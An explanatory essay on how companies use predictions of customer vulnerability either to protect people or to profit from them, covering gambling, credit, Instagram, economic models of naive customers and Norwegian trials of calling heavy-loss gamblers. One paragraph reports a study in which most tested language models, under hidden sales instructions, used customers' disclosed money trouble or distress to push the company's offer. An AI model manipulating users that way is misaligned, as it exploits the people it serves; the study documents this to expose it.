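# Who decides whether a prediction of vulnerability is used to protect people or to profit from them

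## How one prediction can lead to opposite actions

Companies that serve customers online can often predict which customers are in trouble. A betting company records every stake and deposit, a lender records every missed payment, and a social media company records every post on which a user lingers. A chat assistant receives whatever users choose to tell it. A model can use this information to infer that someone is losing control of their gambling, running short of money, in distress or easy to persuade. Any measured or inferred sign of this kind is a *vulnerability signal*. A company can put the signal to *protective use*, reducing the harm the person is likely to suffer even if revenue falls, or to *revenue use*, raising what it earns from that person, and it may base either use on the same prediction.

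Bet Buddy, a commercial product that analyses gamblers' behaviour, was marketed both for protecting customers and for profiting from them. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025) reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 company systems that use customer data to detect gambling harm. It found that Bet Buddy's public description proposed a single algorithm to sort customers into segments, which could be used for interventions against harm, for personalisation and promotions, and for preventing "churn" (customers leaving). If the software placed a man with mounting losses in a segment, the operator might suggest that he set a deposit limit, or might send him a free bet. Vendors published almost nothing about their methods, so the reviewers had to rely on product descriptions and could not tell whether any operator had sent promotions to people the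 software had marked as at risk.

BetBuddy began as a tool for protecting gamblers. Longley (2015), in *Bet Buddy*, interviewed its founder, Simo Dragicevic, about using analytics to identify problem gambling, and noted that operators were already using data analytics to win and keep customers. Playtech, a large supplier of gambling software, bought the firm two years later. It planned to build the tool into the player management system that its licensees run, according to SBC News' *Playtech acquires responsible gambling solutions provider BetBuddy* (2017). According to a company profile published by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV, 2024), Playtech's marketing, customer management and responsible gambling tools are on "one single platform".

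That arrangement is not sinister in itself. According to Vixio's *Artificial Intelligence Set To Play Significant Role In Identifying Problem Gamblers*, the software looks for signs such as chasing losses (betting more to win back lost money), declined deposits, long sessions and more frequent gambling. Apart from declined deposits, a marketing department could use the same signs to identify an engaged customer. The overlap is not limited to one vendor. *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), from Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, found that licensed betting companies use AI both to tailor promotions and to detect harmful play. It warned that commercial deployment may put engagement and revenue ahead of reducing harm.

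### Score, threshold and action rule

What happens to a customer depends on three separate things that people lump together as "the algorithm". A *risk score* is a number from a model that expresses how likely an outcome is for that person, such as default or gambling harm. The *threshold* is the score above which the company acts. The *action rule* determines what the company does at a given score. Two companies can buy the same model and set the same threshold, yet treat the same customer in opposite ways because their action rules differ.

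Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write a threshold policy as

π(X) = 1 if R(X) > t, and 0 otherwise,

where X is what an institution has recorded about a person, R(X) the risk and t the threshold. The 1 means only that the institution acts. What the act consists of comes from outside the formula, as their example from American criminal courts makes plain. Judges use predictions that a defendant will fail to appear in court when they decide on detention before trial. The same predictions also serve to recommend supervised release, which in Cook County, Illinois, means electronic monitoring, while a pilot scheme in Queens, New York, provided counsellors and social services.

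A prediction can also lead to no action. CARE's *Profits over people as the gambling industry embraces AI* (2024) quotes Charles Ritchie of the charity Gambling with Lives, who says bereaved families have given the charity clear evidence of harm-detection algorithms that are "simply not acted on". This is a campaigner's testimony and cannot show how common the failure is, but the failure can occur even when the model is good. In *Combatting problem gambling with data analytics*, Excell (2015) said his company, Featurespace, had searched more than 10 billion gaming machine events from British bookmakers and identified 19 potential markers of harm. The work left the thresholds for later research and the use of the results "up to organisations". A company can even use a score to set prices. Horwitz and Tham of Reuters reported that Meta charged suspected scammers more for advertisements.

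The table gives typical cases from four industries.

| Setting | Typical signal | Protective use | Revenue use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Chasing losses, declined deposits, long sessions | Contact the customer, propose a limit, stop promotions | Send a bonus timed to keep the customer playing |
| Lending | Repeated missed payments, debt that barely shrinks | Offer easier repayment terms, freeze the credit limit | Raise the limit unasked, go on charging late fees |
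| Social media | Lingering on posts about dieting and body shape | Show fewer such posts, point to help | Show more of them, because they hold attention |
| Chat assistants | A remark about anxiety or lack of money | Advise the option that suits the person | Turn the remark into a reason to buy |

British credit cards provide evidence for both lending entries. A long-standing rule of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, requires them to monitor repayment records for signs of difficulty. But when the FCA looked at card fees, it found that in many cases firms kept charging customers whose accounts already showed such signs. In 2017 the charity Citizens Advice reported that 18% of struggling cardholders had received a higher limit in the past year without requesting it, compared with 12% of all users, according to City A.M.'s *Consumer debt*. The gap does not prove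 that lenders targeted struggling customers, because an ordinary credit model may simply classify someone who borrows close to the limit and keeps up the minimum payments as a person with a use for more credit. The FCA has since written part of the action rule itself. Firms must not raise the limit of a customer at risk of financial difficulty, according to ClearScore's *Are credit card companies targeting those struggling debt*.

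### Labelled and unlabelled signals

A *labelled* signal comes from a model built to find vulnerable people. Its builders chose a target, such as gamblers' answers to a standard questionnaire on problem gambling, and trained the model to predict it. The company using the model may still have some latitude. Marionneau and colleagues found that one vendor, Xuvi, advertised that clients could adapt the model to whatever they wished to consider problematic. But the result is stored in a database under a label, so an auditor can ask who read it and what they did next.

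An *unlabelled* signal arises when a company trains a system on revenue or clicks. The system learns which people respond to which offer, and vulnerability may be a large part of why they respond, though no variable is labelled as vulnerability. Liu and colleagues, who discuss matters such as housing support and court supervision, distinguish two ways of selecting people. One ranks them by E[Y(0) | X], the outcome expected if the institution leaves them alone. The other ranks them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the difference that acting is expected to make. If Y is revenue and the intervention is a free bet, the second method selects the customers whose spending the bet is expected to raise most, including people chasing losses if they are the ones who respond most.

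Nasim Binesh, a University of Florida researcher quoted in Mainstreet Daily News' *UF researcher explore ethics of AI in gambling*, warned that profit-optimising systems could do this to players susceptible to addiction. Little research tests her warning. In *Identifying Risks and Ethical Considerations of AI in Gambling*, Ghaharian and Binesh (2024) called for more attention to commercial algorithms. Of the 16 documents they judged relevant, 12 concerned algorithms for reducing harm.

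Instagram may be an example. Researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then sampled the posts they had seen over three months. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed the internal document. Among the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others, according to a summary on the Chinese-language news site cnyes. The researchers stressed that they had found only a correlation, and some of the teenagers may have gone looking for the posts. If the recommendation system did widen the gap, it could have done so using viewing habits alone, without the survey answers.

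Customers may tell a chat assistant about their distress or money trouble, so the company doesn't need to build a system to detect it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models as customer service assistants in 540 invented scenarios. In one, an airline passenger asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a commercial goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the researchers gave it instructions, hidden from the passenger, to promote the voucher, it cited the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take it. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so, although the basic instruction mentioned neither.

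The models differed widely. To isolate the effect of the disclosure, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with a control in which the customer stated the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Under the same plain instruction, mentioning money trouble made the newest Gemini model 21.6 percentage points more likely than in the control to use the customer's situation as leverage, and GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 points less likely. The study measured what assistants wrote in single replies, not whether real customers would have followed the advice, but it clearly shows one signal leading to opposite conduct.

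### What a threshold costs, and whom

The two uses differ most visibly in the action rule, but a company that chooses protection still has to set a threshold. A hypothetical betting company has 100,000 customers, of whom 3,000 are harmed by gambling. Its model is decent but far from perfect.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed customers found | 2,400 | 900 |
| Harmed customers missed | 600 | 2,100 |
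| Others wrongly flagged | 4,850 | 485 |
| Share of flagged customers truly harmed | 33% | 65% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between the thresholds. The high threshold classifies 97.4% of customers correctly and the low one 94.6%, but a company that flagged nobody would still classify 97% correctly. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*. Dragicevic is the founder of Bet Buddy.

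The right action depends on how bad each kind of error is. Medicine has a well-developed way of weighing these errors, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate with ovarian tumours in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Surgeons often use a 10% probability of cancer as the threshold for advanced surgery. They thereby accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, which means they judge the benefit of a necessary operation to be nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. If p is the probability of cancer, B that benefit and H that harm, the surgeon should operate when pB > (1 − p)H, so the threshold is H/(H + B). Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so expertise does not yield a single right answer.

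Moving the betting company from the high threshold to the low one brings in 1,500 more harmed customers and 4,365 more who are fine, or about 2.9 needless contacts for each additional harmed customer found. A needless contact is a message or a phone call, while gambling harm can ruin a household, so by the same reasoning the low threshold looks like the obvious choice.

If a contact cuts a harmed customer's yearly losses to the company by £1,000 and anyone else's by £50, the company loses about £2.64 million in revenue a year at the low threshold and about £0.92 million at the high one. Of the £1.72 million difference, £1.5 million comes from customers whom the company flagged correctly. Finding true cases, which is a surgeon's aim, is therefore the betting company's main expense. If L is the revenue lost on a harmed customer and M the revenue lost on an unharmed one, the company's condition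 for acting becomes p(B − L) > (1 − p)(H + M), where B is now the value that the company itself places on protecting someone. Once L exceeds B, no score is high enough to justify acting. If the action is instead a free bet that raises spending, L becomes negative, and the company has a commercial reason to find as many of the 3,000 as it can.

The figures are invented, but the direction is realistic. Marionneau and colleagues point out that gambling businesses depend on high spenders, who usually have gambling problems, so effective prevention reduces revenue. They also cite a study of sports bettors in which fewer than 1% ever crossed any risk threshold, which suggests the thresholds were too high or the markers were badly chosen.

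There can also be honest reasons for a high threshold. Ghaharian and colleagues argue that warning nearly everybody may undermine trust in protective programmes and drive players to other operators. Staff time is also limited. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) describes a system in which the risk model stays fixed while the threshold varies with ethical priorities, subject to a cap on the share of people the institution can help. But somebody sets that cap, and a betting company that hires only enough staff to telephone 1,400 customers has chosen the high threshold by doing so.

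### Who might be deciding

Managers seem the most likely to decide, since they approve the threshold, the action rule and the budget. But they may have unknowingly delegated the decision to an automatic optimisation target. If a system maximises revenue and nobody has written an exception for vulnerable customers, that target is the action rule. Regulators and courts can impose a *duty of care*, a legal or licence obligation to look for signs of harm among customers and act on them. At least 11 European countries have some such provision for gambling, but Marionneau and colleagues found that the rules usually let the operator choose the concrete measures, which leaves much of the decision to management. Customers can set limits, refuse marketing or leave, but few gamblers use the voluntary tools, according to Ghaharian and colleagues, and customers who cannot see the score or the sales goal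 have little basis for objecting. Several of these parties may share the decision. For example, a regulator may require a company to act, while a manager sets the score at which it does so.

Economic theory can show what a firm that cares only about profit would do with a vulnerability signal, and controlled trials can show how a particular action affects people's behaviour. Customer records can show who received which treatment, but seldom why. Internal documents can show what managers knew and what they weighed it against, and court cases can show what counts in law as knowledge or consent. When rules change, researchers can see whether companies behave differently once the choice is no longer wholly theirs.

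## What economic theory predicts a profit-seeking firm will do

A firm that cares only about profit will want to know whether a vulnerability signal predicts revenue. In many markets it does, because some customers pay charges they did not foresee. *Naivety-based discrimination* means making different offers to people according to how likely they are to misjudge the offer. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) worked out when a firm gains from this practice and how it harms everyone else.

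In their model, a naive customer wrongly predicts what she will end up paying, usually because she wrongly predicts her own behaviour, while a sophisticated customer predicts it correctly. A gambler who believes every evening that he will stop after £20, and never does, is naive in this sense even if he is clever. He would not be naive if he knew that he would not stop and could not help it, but the model does not cover that case.

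### How a bank earns from a mistake

Heidhues and Kőszegi begin with a monopoly bank that spends nothing to provide accounts. It sets a maintenance fee and an overdraft fee of *a* dollars per dollar overdrawn, where *a* can be at most 2. Sophisticated customers overdraw by 2 − *a* dollars, because they find a small overdraft convenient but use it less as the fee rises. Naive customers expect to do the same, but they mistime some bills and overdraw by a further $2, which gives them no benefit.

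Since naive customers expect to behave like the others, they will not pay any more for the account in advance. The bank can profit from their mistake only through the overdraft fee. But a higher overdraft fee also puts people off overdrafts that they would have found useful, and so lowers what every customer will pay for the account. If a share α of the customers is naive, the bank's profit per customer is

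5 − a²/2 + 2αa,

where a²/2 is the value of the useful overdrafts that the fee deters and 2αa is the average unexpected payment. Profit is highest at a = 2α.

Suppose a quarter of a bank's customers are naive and the bank cannot tell which. It charges everyone 50 cents per dollar overdrawn, and a naive customer pays $1 more than she expected. If the bank learns which customers are naive, it offers the sophisticated ones free overdrafts and a $5 maintenance fee. It offers the naive ones a $3 maintenance fee and charges them $2 per dollar overdrawn. At that price naive customers expect not to overdraw, but they overdraw by $2 and pay $4 in overdraft fees, so they pay $7 in total instead of the $3 they expected.

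The bank's profit rises from about $5.13 to $5.50 per customer, while the combined gain of bank and customers falls from about $4.88 to $4.50. The naive customers' loss, averaged over all customers, is 75 cents. The bank gains half of that, and no one gains the rest.

In ordinary price discrimination, by contrast, heavy users overdraw because they value the convenience. Suppose they would pay up to $11 for an account with free overdrafts. A bank that recognises them then drops the overdraft fee to zero and charges them a high maintenance fee. They are worse off, but total welfare rises to its maximum because an overdraft fee no longer deters useful overdrafts. Heavy users who overdraw by mistake do so by the same amounts, so overdraft records alone cannot distinguish the two groups. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest that advertising offers a clue, because a bank has a reason to advertise a quantity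 discount if its heavy users want their overdrafts, but not if they are making mistakes.

### Why knowing who is naive leads to more waste

The general model has an anticipated price, which everybody understands, and an additional price a, which only naive customers end up paying. Charging the additional price causes a waste k(a), such as the lost overdrafts above, and the waste grows faster and faster as the charge rises. However good a deal the firm needs its offer to appear, it does best by choosing a to maximise αa − k(a). This gives the model's central condition:

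k′(a(α)) = α.

The left-hand side is the waste caused by the last pound of the charge, and the right-hand side is the probability that the customer will pay it. A firm that thinks 10% of its customers are naive stops raising the charge when one more pound would waste more than 10p. If it knows that a particular customer is naive, it keeps raising the charge until one more pound would waste a whole pound.

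The same information makes the firm lower the additional price for customers it now knows are sophisticated, so the net effect on welfare depends on the shape of k. Differentiating the condition shows that the additional price rises with α at the rate 1/k″(a), so the waste k(a(α)) rises at the rate k′(a)/k″(a). If that ratio increases with a, every way of sorting customers into more and less naive groups lowers total welfare, provided that the waste arises in trade with both kinds of customer.

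The simplest example is k(a) = a²/2, for which the firm chooses a = α and wastes α²/2 per customer. If 20% of customers are naive and the firm can't sort them, the waste is 0.02 per customer. With perfect sorting, the waste is 0.5 for each naive customer and zero for everyone else, so the average is 0.10, five times as much. Heidhues and Kőszegi think most markets of this type meet the condition. They propose testing this by measuring how hidden charges respond to a tax, but they knew of no such measurement in any market.

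### Whose trade the exploitation distorts

Credit is their main example of waste that falls on everybody. Borrowers in the model plan to repay early, but when the time comes they give later payments only a fraction β of their proper weight. If β is 0.8, an interest rate of 25% makes a borrower just willing to put off repayment, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. To collect more of this interest, the lender offers larger loans than anyone ought to take. Sophisticated borrowers accept them as well as naive ones, because both expect to repay early. A lender who knows that a borrower is sophisticated lends until the last pound is worth a pound to her, but if he knows that she is naive, he lends until it is worth only 75p.

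With mobile phone plans, telling naive customers from careful ones can instead raise total welfare. Careful customers give up their least valuable calls to avoid a charge for extra minutes, while naive customers mean to do so but forget, so only the careful ones lose calls that were worth making. A provider that can tell the two apart perfectly will give careful customers all the minutes they want and collect the extra charges from the rest, which maximises total welfare. But total welfare here is the sum of profits and customers' gains, so a pound that moves from a confused customer to the company does not reduce it. An outcome can therefore be efficient on this measure even if most people would call it exploitation. When few customers are naive, imperfect sorting can lower even total welfare.

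In other markets the waste comes only from trade with naive customers. A car dealer who sells useless rust-proofing makes the same offer whether or not he knows which customers are naive, because sophisticated buyers decline it. Heidhues and Kőszegi put default and the cost of collecting debts in this group. If the firm bears the cost, it raises the additional price until collecting one more pound costs a pound, so default limits the charge without removing it. If the naive customers bear the cost, the firm charges the most it can, because the damage costs it nothing and no customer foresees it and stays away. Much gambling harm is of this second sort, since the operator does not bear the cost of a ruined household budget.

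*Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014), an earlier version of the 2017 article, includes casinos among its applications. In casinos, the waste is an oversupplied extra, such as drinks sold below cost, that keeps naive customers spending. The earlier version also describes a distortion that the 2017 article leaves aside. Profits from naive customers lead competing firms to cut the visible price below cost, which draws in people who value the product at less than it costs to provide. Better information about who is naive usually increases this effect, because firms cut the visible price furthest for the people most likely to misjudge the rest of the price.

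### How firms learn who pays

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, all firms have the same information about a customer, but in practice a company knows far more about its own customers than its rivals do. In *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets*, Johnen (2019) studied the effects of this advantage. Firms in Johnen's model sell identical products in two periods, at a transparent price plus a hidden fee of up to ā. A share α of customers are naive and pay the fee, while the rest are sophisticated and avoid it. After the first period, each firm can see which of its own customers paid the fee, and it can set different prices for the two groups in the second.

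Without this information competition would remove all the profit. Firms would cut the transparent price to c − αā, where c is the cost of the product, and the fees from naive customers would pay for everyone's discount. With the information, a firm can offer the discount to its naive customers and charge the sophisticated ones the full cost c. A rival who wants to win the naive customers cannot see who they are. If he advertises a price below c − αā, he attracts the sophisticated customers as well and loses money on them. The informed firm can therefore keep its naive customers at a price of c − αā and earn (1 − α)ā on each, which makes an average profit of

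α(1 − α)ā

per customer, even though any competitor could sell the same product.

If the hidden fee is £100 and 30% of customers are naive, the profit is £21 per customer. It peaks at £25 when half are naive and falls to £16 when 80% are, because the firm needs sophisticated customers to make poaching unattractive. An education campaign that reduced the share of naive customers from 80% to 50% would therefore raise profits.

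In Johnen's model, the firm makes a better visible offer to the customers it exploits than to others. A retention discount or free bet may therefore indicate that the company has identified a mistake it can profit from. One application Johnen lists is casinos, which give out free drinks and rooms according to how much a person bets. He cites a newspaper report that creditors in the Caesars Entertainment bankruptcy valued the customer loyalty programme at $1 billion, more than any other asset.

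His remedy is to let customers take their usage records to rival firms. If every firm could recognise naive customers, firms would compete for them directly until profits fell to zero. They would still charge the hidden fee, but would offset it with lower transparent prices. The remedy could fail if only a few people shared their records, because the remaining mix of customers might be more profitable.

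### Choosing what the customer sees

Recommendation systems and chat assistants often influence people by selecting products, with no change in price. Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023), in *Steering Fallible Consumers*, modelled an online intermediary that shows a customer one product out of many and earns a commission if she buys it. Her impression of the product is

w = v + m,

where v is its true value to her and m is her mistake in judging it. She buys if the impression is good enough. The commission is the same in either case, so the intermediary can look for products with a high v or products with a high m. Recommending the medically best treatment for a condition that she has been reading about is an example of the former. An example of the latter is recommending a credit card with complicated fees to someone whose messages suggest that she does not understand finance.

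An intermediary with many products and good information about a customer's mistakes can get her to buy almost every time, including things she would otherwise have turned down. If she would mostly have been right to refuse, she is worse off. A fully rational customer would allow for the steering by discounting her impressions, and under a wide range of assumptions she would even gain from it.

A firm can exploit customers' mistakes without any manager deciding to do so. Heidhues and colleagues tentatively argue that much real steering works through mistakes, including steering based on A/B tests (experiments that compare versions of a sales pitch) and on plausible machine learning methods. A better pitch doesn't change the product's value, so any sales it adds must come through customers' mistakes (m).

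Whether a platform's data help or harm users also depends on how long a bad product can pass for a good one, as *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) shows. In its model, a platform offers products of uncertain quality, and some of the bad ones are "glossy", meaning that they hide their faults for a while. A user who has had no bad experience with a product grows more confident in it, so the platform can charge her more. The platform can tell which products are glossy from data about similar users. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform does better by guiding her towards good products, and everyone gains from the data. If it lasts, the platform earns more from the glossy product, and she ends up worse off than if the platform had no data.

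When a product's gloss (the appeal that hides its flaws) lasts and the platform already has many products, adding more leaves users worse off because the platform has more chances to find a glossy one. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games that let new players win early and then sell them in-game purchases. A betting account may be similar, since occasional wins make it hard for bettors to notice that they lose money on average.

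### When protection pays

Most of these models leave out the possibility that customers run out of money. In real markets, a firm that earns more from a customer this month may lose him sooner. Suppose a betting company has identified a man who is chasing losses. If it sends him promotions, he brings in £300 a month for 6 months and then has nothing left or closes the account. If it stops the promotions and persuades him to set a limit, he brings in £60 a month for longer.

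| Action | Revenue per month | Months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | £300 | 6 | £1,800 |
| Protection | £60 | 24 | £1,440 |
| Protection, longer stay | £60 | 36 | £2,160 |

If he would stay for 24 months, promotion wins by £360. If he would stay for 36, protection wins by the same amount without any penalty, and the break-even point is 30 months. More generally, protection pays when

protected revenue > promotion revenue − D − S − qF,

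where D is the expected loss from unpaid debts, S the business that the firm loses elsewhere through a damaged reputation, q the probability that someone catches the misuse and F the penalty per customer.

With a stay of 24 months and no other costs, qF must exceed £360 to deter the company. If the authorities catch 2% of misuse, the penalty must be more than £18,000 per customer, which is ten times what the promotion brought in. If they catch 10%, it must be more than £3,600. A company that treats 10,000 customers this way, and faces a 2% chance that an investigation will uncover the whole practice, would be deterred only if it expected a fine of more than £180 million. Confiscating the extra £360 would deter it only if detection were certain. Companies do make such comparisons, and Meta's internal documents include one of expected fines with revenue.

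How long a customer stays affects the decision only if the person deciding cares about later revenue. A manager whose bonus depends on the first year's revenue compares £1,800 from exploiting the customer with £720 from protecting him, however long he would have stayed if protected. Discounting also favours exploitation, because its revenue arrives sooner. At a discount rate of 1% a month, 36 months of protection is still worth slightly more, at about £1,810 against £1,740, but at 2% a month it is worth less, at about £1,530 against £1,680. The length of stay is also the hardest figure to obtain, because the company never sees how long the same man would have stayed under the other treatment. To estimate it properly, the company would have to assign similar customers to the two treatments at random.

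Lenders lose money when borrowers default, which gives them a reason for restraint that betting companies mostly lack, since gamblers usually pay in advance. If a lender faced the same £360 gap, and pushing customers made one in five of them default, protecting them would be more profitable if the average loss per default was more than £1,800. But a borrower may pay a lot in interest and fees before defaulting, and a regulator has described loans that were profitable for the lender even though the borrower could not afford them.

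Reputation alone would close the gap only if the company lost one other customer worth £1,440 for every four it exploited. That could easily happen after a scandal, but it is much less likely when the exploited customers blame themselves.

### Whether competition and reputation prevent exploitation

In the overdraft example, competition transfers the bank's profit to customers but does not lower the hidden charge. Many economists would object that a company which treats its customers badly should lose them to one that treats them well. But customers compare accounts only on the costs they expect, so if a quarter of them are naive, competing banks would pay people $1 to open an account and still charge 50 cents per dollar overdrawn. If the banks then learn who is naive, the gain to a naive customer falls from about $4.13 to $3 and the gain to a sophisticated one falls from about $5.13 to $5,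 while the banks still make no profit.

A rival might instead expose the hidden charge. But Johnen, drawing on earlier work by Gabaix and Laibson, notes that a customer who learns about the charge also learns to avoid it, so the rival would spend money turning a profitable customer into an unprofitable one. A firm with no customers has less to lose and might expose the charge anyway. In Johnen's model, the established firms prevent this by keeping first-period prices high enough for every rival to hold some customers, although this depends on the established firms settling on the equilibrium that is best for them.

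Firms can also advertise a cheap add-on to customers they classify as sophisticated and hide an expensive one from the rest, as in *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education* (Kosfeld and Schüwer, 2011). This is an equilibrium only if the classification is accurate enough and the share of naive customers is neither very high nor very low. Selective disclosure wastes less than hiding the price from everyone but more than showing it to everyone. Educating the public helps those who learn, but those who don't typically pay more for the basic product, unless the education reaches enough people to make firms show the price to everyone.

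*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) poses a more serious challenge. Most models of naive borrowers have only three periods, but this one allows any number. In every period the borrower means to cut her spending now in return for more later, but she puts the cut off until the next period. Her spending therefore stays smooth until the last period, when she has to make the whole cut. One bad period matters little in a long contract, so the welfare loss shrinks towards zero as the contract gets longer. If that result described real credit markets, regulators would have little reason to correct for borrowers' impatience in long contracts.

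This result depends on two assumptions that often fail. The contract must be exclusive, and the firm must know how strongly the customer favours the present. Gottlieb and Zhang point out that people can hold several credit cards, and the loss then persists however long the relationship lasts. Gamblers can also open accounts with several operators. In this model, better knowledge of the customer's bias makes the outcome more efficient, which counts against trying to prevent harm simply by keeping firms ignorant. Even so, when the firm has the bargaining power, customers end up worse off, by their own long-run preferences, than if they had never signed. The firm earns more from them than it would from people who planned consistently.

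Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, question whether contracts that look exploitative show that borrowers are naive. In their model, borrowers do not know in advance how patient they will be, but may judge the probabilities correctly. Competing lenders still give worse terms to those who turn out impatient, much as they would if borrowers were naive. When borrowers' beliefs are correct, a regulator working under the same constraints cannot improve on the market. A penalty for late repayment is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless other evidence shows that borrowers did not expect to pay it. If borrowers instead overestimate their patience, the inefficiency does not vanish over long horizons, unlike in Gottlieb and Zhang's theorem and the version of it in Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), *Corrigendum*. The results differ because Chatterjee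 and Garrett judge efficiency by different preferences.

Reputation restrains a firm only if its customers learn, and most of these models assume that learning is limited. In Johnen's model, naive customers never discover the hidden fee unless a firm tells them. He defends this assumption with evidence that people repeatedly incur fees they don't know about, and he finds that the results change little if some customers do learn. But he also cites a study in which survey questions about overdrafts made people less likely to pay overdraft fees, so this ignorance is sometimes easy to correct.

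Acemoglu and colleagues make a related assumption, that users do not realise what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any offer of a product other than the one they thought best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform would be unable to use its information even to help them. According to the Brookings Institution's summary of the research, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, it is unclear whether several competing platforms would manipulate users less than one would, and the answer may depend on how far consumers recognise that they could be manipulated. Asking for consent does not easily solve the problem. Heidhues and Kőszegi found in follow-up work that a naive customer agrees too readily to the use of her data, because she does not understand that the firm will use it to exploit her.

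## Trials of contacting gamblers who lose heavily

In 2017 Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, agreed to a randomised trial involving the customers who had lost the most money. It telephoned customers and offered to tell them how much they had lost. A company needs this kind of random comparison to measure what protecting a customer costs it. Other operators tend to treat customers who lose heavily as VIPs, and British companies gave bonuses to their heaviest spenders.

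### The Norwegian trial

For *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (2020), Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues started with the 10,000 customers who had lost the most over the previous 12 months, the top 0.5%. From these they formed 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex, close in age and within about 10% of each other in net losses. They randomly assigned one member of each group to get a phone call, one to get a letter and one to get no contact. The average participant was 53 years old and had lost 88,197 kroner in 2016, or about €9,300.

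The callers had trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. They asked the customer to guess his losses for the past year and offered to tell him the real figure. They encouraged him to think about his gambling, explained loss limits and breaks from play, and helped him set up either if he wanted to. The average call took six minutes. The letter covered the same topics.

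Most customers greatly underestimated their losses. In Jonsson's *New research*, a post on Norsk Tipping's website, the lead researcher says they typically guessed between 20% and 60% of the true amount. The economic models of naive customers assume a similar misjudgement, but about future payments rather than past ones.

The main outcome was *theoretical loss*, the amount a gambler would lose on average given the stakes and the house advantage:

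theoretical loss = amount staked × (1 − share of stakes paid back).

Someone who bets €100 on a game that pays back 85% has a theoretical loss of €15, whether or not he wins that evening. This measure removes luck, which could otherwise hide a real change in behaviour. It is also the revenue the operator can expect from those bets, so any reduction caused by the call is both the customer's gain and the operator's loss.

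| Group | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Fall over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| No contact | 3% | 7% |

*Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports the 12-month figures, and the 12-week figures come from an earlier paper listed on Stockholm University's *Jakob Jonsson* page. The effect of the phone call hardly faded in a year, which is unusual in a field where most studies follow people for a few weeks. Since the letter gave the same information as the call, the gap between 13% and 30% suggests that the conversation mattered more than the information, though the researchers could not tell how many people had read the letter.

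The 12-month percentages are "per protocol", meaning that they cover only people who received what the researchers had planned for them. The callers completed calls with 633 of the 1,003 customers they were meant to reach. The researchers analysed only the 596 triplets in which both the call and the letter had arrived, and dropped the other triplets whole so that the three groups stayed alike in age, sex and past losses. But people who answer the phone and agree to discuss their gambling may be readier to cut down than people who never pick up, and the uncontacted members of those triplets were not selected in this way. The comparison of 30% with 7% may therefore overstate the call's effect.

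An "intention-to-treat" analysis avoids the problem by comparing everyone as assigned, including those whom nobody reached. The phone group still did better than the uncontacted group in this analysis, with a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a difference. If the customers who missed their call behaved like the uncontacted group, the phone group as a whole would have cut its theoretical loss by roughly 21%. The letter's advantage over no contact was statistically significant only in this larger sample.

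Norsk Tipping had no say in the design or in what the researchers published, but it supplied the data, which included all of its customers' bets with the company but not their bets elsewhere. The company had almost 80% of Norway's regulated market, but participants could also use other sites, and they may have moved some of their gambling there instead of reducing it.

### Which gamblers responded

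The researchers sorted the participants into six types by what they had played in the 12 weeks before the trial. The largest types played mainly online casino games, sports betting, lotteries or video lottery terminals (similar to slot machines). Within the phone group, the types differed little in how much they cut down. Casino players reduced their losses somewhat more than lottery players, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

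Casino players and people who mixed lotteries with other games clearly did better with a call than with a letter. Sports bettors and terminal players did better with a call only between particular periods. Lottery players did no better with a call, so a company could send them a letter and save the cost of calling. They were also the least motivated at the end of the call. The callers judged 26% of them ready to act, compared with 58% of casino players. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* calls these findings preliminary, and the comparisons between phone and letter leave out the uncontacted group.

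A 2023 analysis, also summarised by Stockholm University, followed individual customers through the year and included some who were not contacted. It found that the call had the largest effect among people with the highest theoretical losses. This is encouraging for prevention, but costly for the operator because these customers bring in the most money.

### Calls outside the trial

Norsk Tipping made the calls permanent. *Care calls* (2026), a conference abstract from the company, reports that thousands of players receive one each year. A 2026 study by Jonsson and other researchers covered 4,752 customers whom the company had tried to call between 2022 and 2024. According to a summary by Landauer, 57% completed a call and nearly 44% lowered their loss limit during it. In the following 12 weeks they gambled on fewer days and lost less, with small to medium reductions on every measure.

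Customers over 30 with high losses changed least, along with those the company's tracking system had long classed as high-risk. The largest reductions came from people who had sought contact through a company self-help service, new customers with high losses, and customers who had recently moved into the high-risk class. Calls seem to work best before heavy gambling has become a habit.

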